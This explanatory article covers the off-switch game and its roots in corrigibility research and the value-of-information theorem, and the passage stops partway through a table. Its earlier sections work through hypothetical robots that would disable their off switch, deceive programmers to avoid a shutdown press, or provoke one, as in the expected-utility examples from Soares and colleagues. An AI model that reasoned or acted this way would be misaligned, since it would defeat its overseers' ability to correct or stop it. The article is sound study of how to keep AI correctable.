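# Why an uncertain robot lets a human switch it off: value of information and the off-switch game

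## The shutdown question before 2016, and the terms needed

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot, a human and a switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues built it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when a machine that pursues a goal has a reason to let a person turn it off. The robot works for the human but does not know exactly what the human wants. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human chooses well and the robot is unsure whether its action would help or harm, the robot expects to do best by letting the human decide. The result takes only a few lines to prove and is closely related to an older theorem in decision theory, which says that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility. Much of the later work on the model examines how much of the result still holds when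 the human makes mistakes or the robot starts from wrong assumptions.

People who hear that an advanced AI system might misbehave often answer that somebody could simply turn it off. Alan Turing considered this long before the off-switch game, in a 1951 radio address where he mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. Whether this works depends partly on ordinary engineering, such as how quickly anyone notices the trouble, and partly on whether the machine's own calculations give it a reason to interfere.

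### Why a fixed objective works against the switch

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early argument that AI systems would resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) used the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and counted self-protection as one. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so letting someone turn it off rates very low if the goal is to play chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that the reasoning is simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to follow, and recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to dispute it.

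Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the four people who devised the off-switch game, made the argument using the example of fetching coffee instead of playing chess. The slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) include his line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a June 2016 article in Scientific American, Russell stressed that nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because it follows from having a purpose that only a working machine can achieve.

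A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by some standard. *Expected utility* is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that delivered coffee has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, and that there is a probability p that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 1 − p. If it disables the switch first, and doing so doesn't reduce utility, its expected utility is 1. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher expected utility whenever p is above zero. When writers in this field say that a robot "prefers" something or "has an incentive", they don't have to mean more than that one option has a higher expected utility than another.

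*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public exchange from 2019 in which Russell gave a more shocking version. His robot has a button that switches off the human, and pressing it is part of the optimal plan for fetching coffee. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, replied that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He added that this robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. The neuroscientist Tony Zador doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan, since people retaliate, and said an omnipotent robot could just as well put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things to avoid.

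These objections concern how likely anyone is to build such a machine and how drastic its best plan would be, but they do not change the calculation. LeCun's safeguard changes it by adding a penalty of c for tampering. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − c, so the robot leaves the switch alone as long as c is larger than p. This works only for the kinds of tampering that the penalty covers, and only if the designers have set it high enough for every situation the robot will meet.

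The argument also holds only in most cases. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation among the subgoals that serve many different final goals, but notes exceptions, especially where other agents' behaviour depends on the agent's goals. A robot will also shut itself down at once if its objective rates "off" above anything else it can do. Hadfield-Menell's 2016 slides, *The Off Switch*, describe this as a trap for the designer, because a fixed reward commits the robot to one preference about its switch, so the robot either resists shutdown or is useless. Yet people install off switches because they do not know in advance which state they will want.

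### Corrigibility and indifference

The most careful attempt before 2016 to write an objective that avoids the trap was *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

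They then cut the problem down to a single shutdown button and asked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

The obvious construction uses two utility functions, N for normal operation and S for shutdown. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. N sets the score if they didn't press it, and S sets the score if they did. The difficulty is choosing how much S should be worth relative to N. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, a successful shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent's expected score is then 7. If it can deceive the programmers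 in a way that lowers N by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it deceives them. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite incentive. The agent now expects 15 if it behaves, but 18.9 if it gives up 1 unit of N to make the chance of a press nine in ten, so it might deliberately do something alarming to get the button pressed.

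At a shutdown value of exactly 10 neither trick pays. But what normal operation is worth changes as the agent acts and learns, so a balance struck at the start will not last. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a method of Stuart Armstrong's. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI system that was indifferent to the explosion, and so had no reason to seize the detonator. In the 2015 version, the agent receives a correction on top of S whenever there is a press. For a first action a, the correction is

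f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where E[ ] stands for expected utility under the stated conditions. The correction cancels what the agent expects from shutdown and pays it what it would have expected from carrying on. Both branches are then worth E[N | no press, a], whatever the probability of a press, and no trick that costs anything is worth its price. The agent also does shut down after a press, because f does not depend on its last action and so cannot change which last action is best.

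The correction works by removing S from the agent's first choice, which causes problems. Soares and colleagues described an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes some effort, which lowers N slightly. Failing to do so would be terrible according to S, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that loss, so it makes no effort at all. Their second example uses a coin worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss can expect 5. The agent instead builds a small arm to press its own button on tails, which raises its expectation to 10 because the coin has landed heads in every case without a press.

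They concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later summarized the work as achieving, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This follows from the formula, because a term designed to make two branches equal cannot also make the agent favour the branch in which its switch still works. An indifferent robot has no incentive to protect its switch, so it will let the switch decay if upkeep takes any resources.

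Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, but did not expect this to help much. They gave the example of an agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whatever produces it. The agent would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off by programmers who wanted it to stop drugging everyone. Further learning would not correct the agent because the mistake is in the rule it uses to learn what is good.

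### A robot that does not know what the human wants

The off-switch game also relies on uncertainty, the approach they doubted, but here the robot is uncertain about the human's own utility. U is the utility to the human of the action the robot is considering, and being off has a utility of 0. A positive U means the human is better off if the robot acts, and a negative U means she is better off if it stops. The robot does not know U, but it has a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the possible values of U before it has observed anything relevant. For example, a robot's prior might give equal probability to +60 and −40.

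If the robot then observes evidence about U, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*, the probabilities after the observation. Suppose the human frowns at the plan, which she would do with probability 0.8 if U were −40 and 0.2 if U were +60. The robot began with even odds, and a frown is four times as likely in the bad case, so it now gives the bad case a probability of 0.8. The average value of U falls from +10 to −20.

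An *assistance game* is a setting in which a machine learns a person's goal in order to serve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the original formal version, often shortened to CIRL. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the human's payoff. The human knows the reward function that determines this payoff, while the robot has only a prior over the possible reward functions and learns by watching the human. A robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should learn to have coffee ready for that person, but should not start wanting coffee itself. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game and the off-switch game as another example.

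### Uncertainty that averages out

It would be natural to think that the uncertainty is already doing the work, and that a robot which knows it might cause a loss of 40 will tread more carefully than one that is sure of a small gain. It will not. For the robot with equal odds on +60 and −40, the expected utility of acting is

½ × 60 + ½ × (−40) = +10,

which is what a robot certain of +10 would compute. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them, so both act. A robot torn between +1,010 and −990 would act as well. Only the mean of U enters the sum, and the spread drops out. Nor can one object that large losses deserve extra weight, because a utility is supposed to include that weight already. If a particular disaster is worse than −40, then −40 was the wrong number for it.

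The CIRL paper contains an example with more options. A robot makes office supplies for a human who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose it thinks the human is equally likely to care only about paperclips or only about staples. Ninety of either item is then worth 45 on average, and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes the mixed batch, even though either kind of human would prefer 90 of the item they care about. A robot convinced that θ is exactly one half calculates the same three values and makes the same choice.

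The same holds for a robot that acts over many steps. A plan's expected total reward is an average over the ways events might unfold and over the reward functions that might be right. If nothing the robot observes along the way depends on which reward function is right, the order of the two averages doesn't matter, so the robot can replace the possible reward functions with their mean before planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) includes a proof of this for bounded returns, which generalizes a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated this equivalence as well known, and thought it explained why AI research had paid little attention to uncertainty about rewards.

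This conclusion holds only if the robot can learn nothing more. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an intermediate case, where an agent has a fixed chance at each step of learning the true reward function. Its best policy balances collecting the average reward now against staying able to pursue whichever reward function proves correct. The longer the expected wait, the more the average counts, and an agent that will never learn the true reward function just maximizes the average.

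So the uncertain robot, left to itself, treats its switch as the coffee robot does. Suppose the switch has a 0.2 probability of going off regardless of the value of U, as it might if lightning struck the robot. Leaving the switch in working order is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and disabling it is worth 10. If the mean of U were negative, the robot would switch itself off instead. The expected value of leaving a randomly triggered switch in place is a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

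Unlike lightning, a person who knew U would press the switch if U were −40 and leave it alone if U were +60. What changes for the robot when such a person holds the switch?

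## The value of free information, 1931 to 1967

The switch now carries information about U, which connects the problem to an older theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their own argument "exactly analogous" to that theorem. It is usually named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in a three-page note in 1967, though several people had reached some version of it before him.

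The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle about probability. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson imagined a playing card lying face down. It comes from a full pack, so the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then somebody notices a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. Each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it, and the puzzle is why anyone should prefer to act on the second. John Maynard Keynes had found a version of this question "highly perplexing" in 1921. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs her answer. Someone who bets many times using the fuller description will abandon the gamble they would otherwise have chosen only for one that now has a higher expected gain, so their total expected gain cannot be smaller.

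Before he died in January 1930, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in two manuscript pages that were not published until 1990. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. Savage (1972) proved the theorem within a general theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In 1966 Ronald Howard put a price on information by imagining a clairvoyant whom a company could consult before bidding for a contract. Good's note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived the puzzle in 1957 with the example of a bet on a horse. Good remarked that Ayer and the others in the discussion, seventeen philosophers of science in all, had overlooked the connection with rational choice.

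### The proof

Savage's own example is a shopper deciding how many grapes to buy, up to three pounds. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The utilities are as follows.

| Pounds bought | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | ½ |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without more information, the shopper should buy one pound. The grocer then offers a few grapes to taste. Should the shopper accept?

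In general there are finitely many states s, with prior probabilities p(s), and finitely many options a, each with a utility u(a, s) in each state. Exactly one of finitely many signals e will arrive, with a probability that may depend on the state. Someone who decides now can expect

V₀ = max over a of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

Someone who waits for the signal updates to the posterior p(s | e) and picks whichever option is then best. Before the signal arrives, the value of doing this is an average over the signals:

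V₁ = Σₑ p(e) × [max over a of Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)].

The theorem is that V₁ ≥ V₀. To prove it, let a* be an option that is best under the prior.

1. Whatever signal arrives, a* is still available. The best option under the posterior therefore has at least as high a posterior expected utility as a* has: max over a of Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a*, s).
2. Multiply both sides by p(e) and add up over all the signals. The left side becomes V₁, and the right side becomes Σₑ p(e) Σₛ p(s | e) u(a*, s).
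3. The posteriors average back to the prior, because Σₑ p(e) p(s | e) = p(s). The right side is therefore Σₛ p(s) u(a*, s), which is V₀.

Savage stated the first step as "the person is free to ignore the observation." A robot that listens to a human has this freedom, but one that defers to the human does not. The difference begins to matter when the human makes mistakes.

Good arranged the same proof differently. His version can be pictured as a table with a row for each option and a column for each signal, where each cell holds the option's posterior expected utility multiplied by the probability of the signal. The expected utility of deciding now is the largest row total, which can't exceed the expected utility of deciding later, the sum of each column's largest cell.

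In Savage's grape example, the taste falls into one of five grades, with the lower ones suggesting poor fruit. Given the posterior probabilities after tasting, the shopper should buy nothing if the grade is the lowest, one pound if it is the second or third, two if it is the fourth and three if it is the fifth. Tasting first has an expected utility of 161/128, or about 1.26, compared with 1 for buying straight away.

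All of the extra 33/128 comes from grades that change the purchase. The lowest grade contributes 7/128 by preventing a bad buy, the fourth contributes 1/128, and the highest contributes 25/128. The two middle grades contribute nothing, since the shopper buys one pound after either, just as without a taste. A signal that changes someone's beliefs about the state but not their choice adds nothing to the gain. In general, the gain is zero if one option is best after every possible signal, and positive otherwise.

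Tasting can still leave the shopper worse off on a given day. There is a 1 in 128 chance that the grapes are excellent but the taste gets the lowest grade, and tasting then leads the shopper to pass up a good purchase. The theorem compares averages calculated from the decision-maker's own prior, so an onlooker who thinks that prior is wrong can't use the theorem to conclude that tasting helps on average.

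### The same proof as a curve

Hosiasson also described a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which is possible only in fine weather. Suppose that the trip has utility +60 if the weather is fine and −40 if it rains, the same numbers the robot faced, and that staying at home has utility 0. If p is the probability of fine weather, the expected utility of going is

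60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40.

Plotted against p, this is a straight line rising from −40 to 60. Staying at home is a flat line at 0, and the two cross at p = 0.4. The photographer's best expected payoff is the higher of the two lines at each p, so it stays at 0 until p = 0.4 and then rises. The highest of several straight lines always forms a *convex* curve, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below it. More options add more lines, and more states turn the lines into planes, but the result is still convex.

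*Jensen's inequality* holds for every convex function f and every uncertain quantity X:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

Here f is the photographer's curve and X is the probability of fine weather after the signal, which the photographer can't know beforehand. The left side is the value of deciding after the signal. E[X] equals the prior, because the posteriors average to the prior, so the right side, f(E[X]), is the value of deciding now. Savage gave this as a second proof of the theorem. Ramsey had also argued from a convex curve, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces the diagram from Ramsey's manuscript.

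Suppose that fine weather and rain are equally likely, and that a forecast is right 80% of the time in either case. The forecast will move the photographer's probability of fine weather from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. The height of the curve is 40 at 0.8 and 0 at 0.2, so the average height after the forecast is 20, compared with 10 at 0.5.

If the photographer could learn U itself, the utility of the trip, the inequality would take the form that the off-switch game uses:

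E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

On the right, the decision-maker averages the good and bad cases and then chooses between that average and 0. On the left, the decision-maker chooses first, so every loss becomes a 0 before averaging. The graph of max(U, 0) is a hinge, flat while U is negative and rising one for one after that. This case hardly needs Jensen's inequality, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, so its average is never below E[U] or 0.

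The left side is strictly larger whenever U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. For the photographer, the left side is ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 and the right side is 10. The difference of 20 is the average loss avoided, ½ × 40. If the mean of U had been negative, the photographer would have stayed at home without the information, and the difference would have been the average gain from the trips worth making.

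### Perfect information and garbled signals

*Perfect information* is a signal that settles which state obtains. Savage called such observations "definitive" and offered Old Mother Hubbard's look into the cupboard as an example. No signal can be worth more. A shopper who knew the quality of the grapes would buy nothing if they were poor, one pound if fair and three if excellent, for an expected utility of

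¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 2.

Perfect information is therefore worth 1 to the shopper, nearly four times as much as the taste. Buying two pounds makes sense only as a compromise when the shopper is unsure of the quality, like the mixed batch of paperclips and staples.

A signal is a *garbling* of another if it could be produced from the other by adding random errors that do not depend on the state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) expresses this as the condition that, given the original signal, the garbled one is independent of the state. Suppose the photographer misses the forecast and asks a neighbour, who mixes up "fine" and "rain" one time in four, whatever the weather will be. The neighbour's report is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The trip has an expected utility of 25 after "fine" and −5 after "rain", so the photographer goes only after "fine".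 The expected utility averaged over both reports is 12.5.

| What the photographer hears | How often it is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 |
| The forecast from a neighbour who errs two times in five | 56% | 10 |
| The forecast from a neighbour who errs one time in four | 65% | 12.5 |
| The forecast itself | 80% | 20 |
| The actual weather in advance | 100% | 30 |

A report from the neighbour who errs two times in five has no value. Even after a report of rain, the trip has an expected utility of +4, so the photographer goes whatever the neighbour says. On the graph, both possible posteriors lie to the right of 0.4, on the same straight stretch of the curve, so averaging over them gives no gain. The report also does no harm, provided the photographer knows how unreliable it is.

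Anyone who has the original signal can add the errors themselves, so the original is at least as good as the garbled version for every decision-maker, whatever their prior and whatever is at stake. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this from convexity and called the better signal "sufficient". The converse is harder to prove. It states that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the other is a garbling of it. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

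*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this ordering of signals is only partial. For many pairs, neither signal is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the decision. Suppose one friend can tell only whether grapes are poor and another can tell only whether they are excellent. Savage's shopper does better with the second friend, with an expected value of 1.75 instead of 1.25. If the shop sells only a single one-pound bag, the shopper does better with the first friend, whose advice still gives an expected value of 1.25. The second friend's advice then gives 1, the same as buying without advice.

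### What the theorem assumes

Without its conditions, the theorem's conclusion "is clearly false", as Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts it. The conditions are these:

- The information costs nothing.
- Getting it leaves the options and their utilities unchanged.
- The decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is sure to do so after the signal too.
- The decision-maker is sure to update by *conditionalization*, the formal name for moving from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule.
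- The states are independent of the acts.
- Exactly one of the possible signals arrives, and where there are infinitely many states or signals, the probabilities still add up in the usual way.

If information costs money, the price is subtracted from the expected gain. In an example from *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), an investor can choose between a bond worth 1 and a stock worth 2/3 on average. Knowing in advance which will do better raises the expected utility from 1 to 7/3, so the knowledge is worth buying for anything less than 4/3. Savage also counted distress against information, and thought that a sick person who declines to learn whether the illness is fatal may be perfectly rational. Gathering information can also take time. Skyrms pointed out that if there were always another piece of free information to come, someone who always waited for the next one would never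 act.

Skyrms illustrated the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up before it is needed. Similarly, Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI assistant's proposal might change the preferences it was meant to reveal.

The two conditions about being sure are easy to miss because the proof relies on them without stating them, when it assumes that the decision-maker will take the best option under the posterior. Skyrms's counterexamples are a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option, and a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also showed that the theorem holds even without a definite piece of evidence, as long as the decision-maker trusts the coming change of mind. This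 means that if they suppose they will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, they must give it 0.7 now under that supposition. Ulysses does not trust the change of mind that the sirens would cause. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, and he doesn't regard that as learning, so he sensibly arranges not to hear it or not to be able to act on it. It can be rational for an agent to refuse free information if it doubts its own updating or follows a rule of choice other than expected utility.

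The condition on acts and states fails in Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the subject would also take a visible $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by the outcome one would expect on learning that one had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. If the experimenter offers a free look inside before the choice, a follower of this theory will refuse, according to Skyrms. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can also fail in games where a player's actions change the probabilities of the states. In the basic off-switch game, U already has its value before the robot moves, and the robot's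 actions cannot change it.

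## The off-switch game with a rational human, 2016

In the off-switch game, a person who knows U controls the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the rest of the model as simple as they could. They compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract game that models many messier situations. At the extreme, they wrote, the two players in the off-switch game could represent all of humanity and all AI systems.

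### The rules of the game

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, giving the human no chance to stop it, whether by disabling the switch or bypassing her in some other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to decide. She then either allows the action, and the robot carries it out, or switches the robot off.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
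|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff and differ only in what they know about U. U is drawn from the robot's prior before the game starts, so in the basic game the prior is correct by assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human can't fully tell the robot what she wants because she can't write down her utility function correctly. People who give objectives to complex AI systems are usually in this position. She can tell the robot something about her utility function, and the prior describes the uncertainty that remains. In the game she has to judge only a single proposal, which is easier than writing down the whole function. Someone who could never list everything that makes a hotel good may still know at once that they don't want to stay in a particular one. A long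 plan with consequences she can't foresee would be much harder to judge, and the basic game leaves that difficulty out.

The robot can also be uncertain about facts. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted, a robot might know its owner's utility function exactly and still choose something disastrous because it lacks information the owner has. If it knows exactly how much she hates noise, but not that builders are working next door to the hotel, it is still uncertain about U. The proof below requires only uncertainty about U, whatever the source.

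Economists study a similar relationship between a *principal*, such as a company, and an *agent*, such as an employee, and ask which incentives would make the agent act in the principal's interest. The robot has no interests of its own that a wage would have to offset, but its objective can still differ from the human's because nobody can write a reward function in advance that is right for every situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened this to incomplete contracts, which don't cover everything that might happen.

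### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action when its utility is U. Deferring pays U if she allows it and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is E[π(U)U]. Without her, the robot would choose the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If Δ is positive, a robot that maximizes expected utility defers. If Δ is negative, it acts or switches itself off without asking. If Δ is 0, deferring is exactly as good as the best alternative, and the model doesn't determine what the robot will do.

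Once the robot has proposed the action, the human chooses between U and 0. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so π(U) is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that with a rational human, Δ is never negative. It also states that Δ is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to positive values of U and some to negative values. The proof becomes very short if we separate the good that the action might do from the harm. Let

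G = E[max(U, 0)] and L = E[max(−U, 0)].

G is the expected gain from the action if every harmful case counts as 0. L is the expected loss if every helpful case counts as 0. Both are finite if U has a finite mean.

1. If U is at least 0, the human allows the action and deferring pays U. Otherwise she switches the robot off and deferring pays 0. Deferring therefore always pays max(U, 0), and its expected utility is G.
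2. Every value of U equals max(U, 0) − max(−U, 0). Taking averages gives E[U] = G − L, which is the expected utility of acting.
3. Deferring beats acting by G − (G − L) = L, and it beats switching off by G − 0 = G. Since Δ measures the advantage over the better of these alternatives, it is the smaller of the two numbers: Δ = min(G, L).
4. G and L are averages of quantities that never fall below 0, so neither can be negative. Therefore Δ ≥ 0.
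5. Suppose that U has some chance of being positive. Then there is a number u above 0 that U exceeds with some positive probability ε. (If U had no chance of exceeding 1, or ½, or ⅓, and so on for ever, it would have no chance of exceeding 0.) This makes G at least u × ε, which is positive. The same reasoning shows that L is positive if U has some chance of being negative. If both hold, then Δ > 0, and deferring is the only best move.

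For the robot with equal odds of +60 and −40, G is 30 and L is 20, so Δ is 20. This equals the photographer's gain from knowing the weather in advance.

Deferring to a rational human is at least as good as acting or switching off in every case, as well as on average, because it yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0. Unlike the taste of grapes that could mislead Savage's shopper, a rational human's answer never misleads the robot. The human also doesn't need to trust the robot's probabilities, because when it defers she gets the better of U and 0, however badly it estimated U. Even a robot with a poor prior would defer to her, provided the prior gives some probability to both negative and positive values of U.

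Her answer reveals only the sign of U, but knowing the exact number would not help the robot, because its only decision is whether the action goes ahead. So Δ equals the value of perfect information about U. The robot would also have no reason to overrule a rational human, so it makes no difference, as Neth observes, whether her answer takes effect automatically or the robot chooses again after hearing it.

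### The mistakes that the human would catch

Suppose the mean of U is positive, so a robot left to itself would act. Acting is a mistake whenever U is negative, and the loss is then −U. The expected loss from these mistakes is L. Because E[U] = G − L, a positive mean also makes L smaller than G, so Δ equals L.

If the mean is negative, the robot would switch itself off. This is a mistake whenever U is positive, because the robot misses a gain of U, and its expected loss from these mistakes is G. G is smaller than L in this case, so Δ equals G. In both cases, Δ is the amount the robot expects to lose through its own mistakes, all of which a rational human would prevent.

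The incentive therefore discourages the robot from giving up when it should act, as well as from acting when it shouldn't, although people usually discuss only the latter. A robot with a negative mean has just as much reason to ask before giving up. This is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant when they added that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off. To defer, the robot shows the human what it proposes to do rather than waiting for someone to intervene. They suggested that the same incentive could lead a system to seek out human oversight.

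Public health researchers also use the value of information to decide which studies are worth doing. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give the example of a decision-maker who will adopt a policy against traffic pollution if it is expected to prevent more than k strokes a year. The policy's net benefit is uncertain, like U, and keeping things as they are counts as 0. For a policy that halves transport emissions, their model gives a 95% probability that it would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. If k were 50, more research would hardly ever change the decision and so would be worth very little, but if k were 400, it could easily change the decision.

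The same is true of the robot's questions. Suppose its prior gives equal odds to +10 and +1,010. This robot is far more uncertain about U than the one with +60 and −40, but it would be right to act in either case, so L is 0 and therefore Δ is 0. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if there is some chance that the robot's best choice is wrong.

### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrated the game in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. Neth retells the example with an assistant called Rob and its owner Alice. Rob's prior for U is *uniform* between −40 and 60, so U is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The mean is 10, so Rob would book the hotel if it couldn't ask Alice.

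If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that U is above 0 and Alice approves. In those cases U lies somewhere between 0 and 60 and averages 30. In the other 40% of cases she says no and the payoff is 0. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

compared with 10 for booking straight away and 0 for doing nothing. The incentive to defer is 8. Counting Rob's mistakes gives the same number. Rob would be wrong to book 40% of the time, and the booking would then cost Alice 20 on average, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

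The robot that thought U was either +60 or −40 also had a mean of 10, but its incentive was 20. Rob's incentive is smaller because most of the bad cases in its prior are mild. The spread of a robot's prior had no effect on the earlier calculation, but once the robot can ask the human, it affects how much the answer is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stressed that their reasoning still applies if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Neth illustrates this by moving the range of U up to between −10 and 90. Rob is now 90% certain that Alice would like the hotel, and booking it straight away is worth 40. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.9, and U averages 45 when she does, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the incentive has fallen to 0.5.

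It has fallen by a factor of 16 because two things shrank together. Rob is now wrong a quarter as often as before, one time in ten instead of four in ten, and its average mistake is also a quarter as large, 5 instead of 20. In general, if the prior is uniform over a range of width w, and the part below 0 has length b and is no more than half the range, then

Δ = (b/w) × (b/2) = b²/2w.

With w at 100, this gives 8 for b = 40 and 0.5 for b = 10. If the range began at 0 or higher, Rob would have no incentive to ask, but would lose nothing by asking.

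Deferring also helps when Rob would otherwise not book. If U were uniform between −60 and 40, its mean would be −10, so Rob would not book on his own. Alice would approve a proposal 40% of the time, with an average gain of 20 when she did, so deferring would be worth 8 and doing nothing would be worth 0. The incentive to defer is again 8, but it now comes from good hotels that Rob would have passed over.

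### How fast the incentive fades

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the *normal* or *Gaussian* distribution, the bell curve, for a prior that trails off gradually instead of stopping at fixed limits. Its mean is μ, and its standard deviation σ measures its spread. They plotted Δ for different values of μ and σ. For a rational human, Δ also has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive.

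Write U = μ + σZ, where Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let φ be the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and let Φ be the probability that Z falls below that point. U is positive when Z is above −μ/σ, which happens with probability Φ(μ/σ). Over that region, the average of U splits into two parts:

G = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × (the integral of zφ(z) from −μ/σ upwards).

The slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), so the integral is simply φ(−μ/σ). This is the same as φ(μ/σ), since the curve is symmetric. Hence

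G = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

To get Δ, subtract max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, this leaves μΦ(μ/σ) − μ, which is −μΦ(−μ/σ), plus σφ(μ/σ). If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μΦ(μ/σ) is already −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). A single formula covers both cases:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Here Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the probability that the human overrules the choice the robot would have made on its own. With σ set to 1, the formula gives these values:

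| Mean of U (μ) | Chance that the human overrules the robot | Average loss she prevents when she does | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
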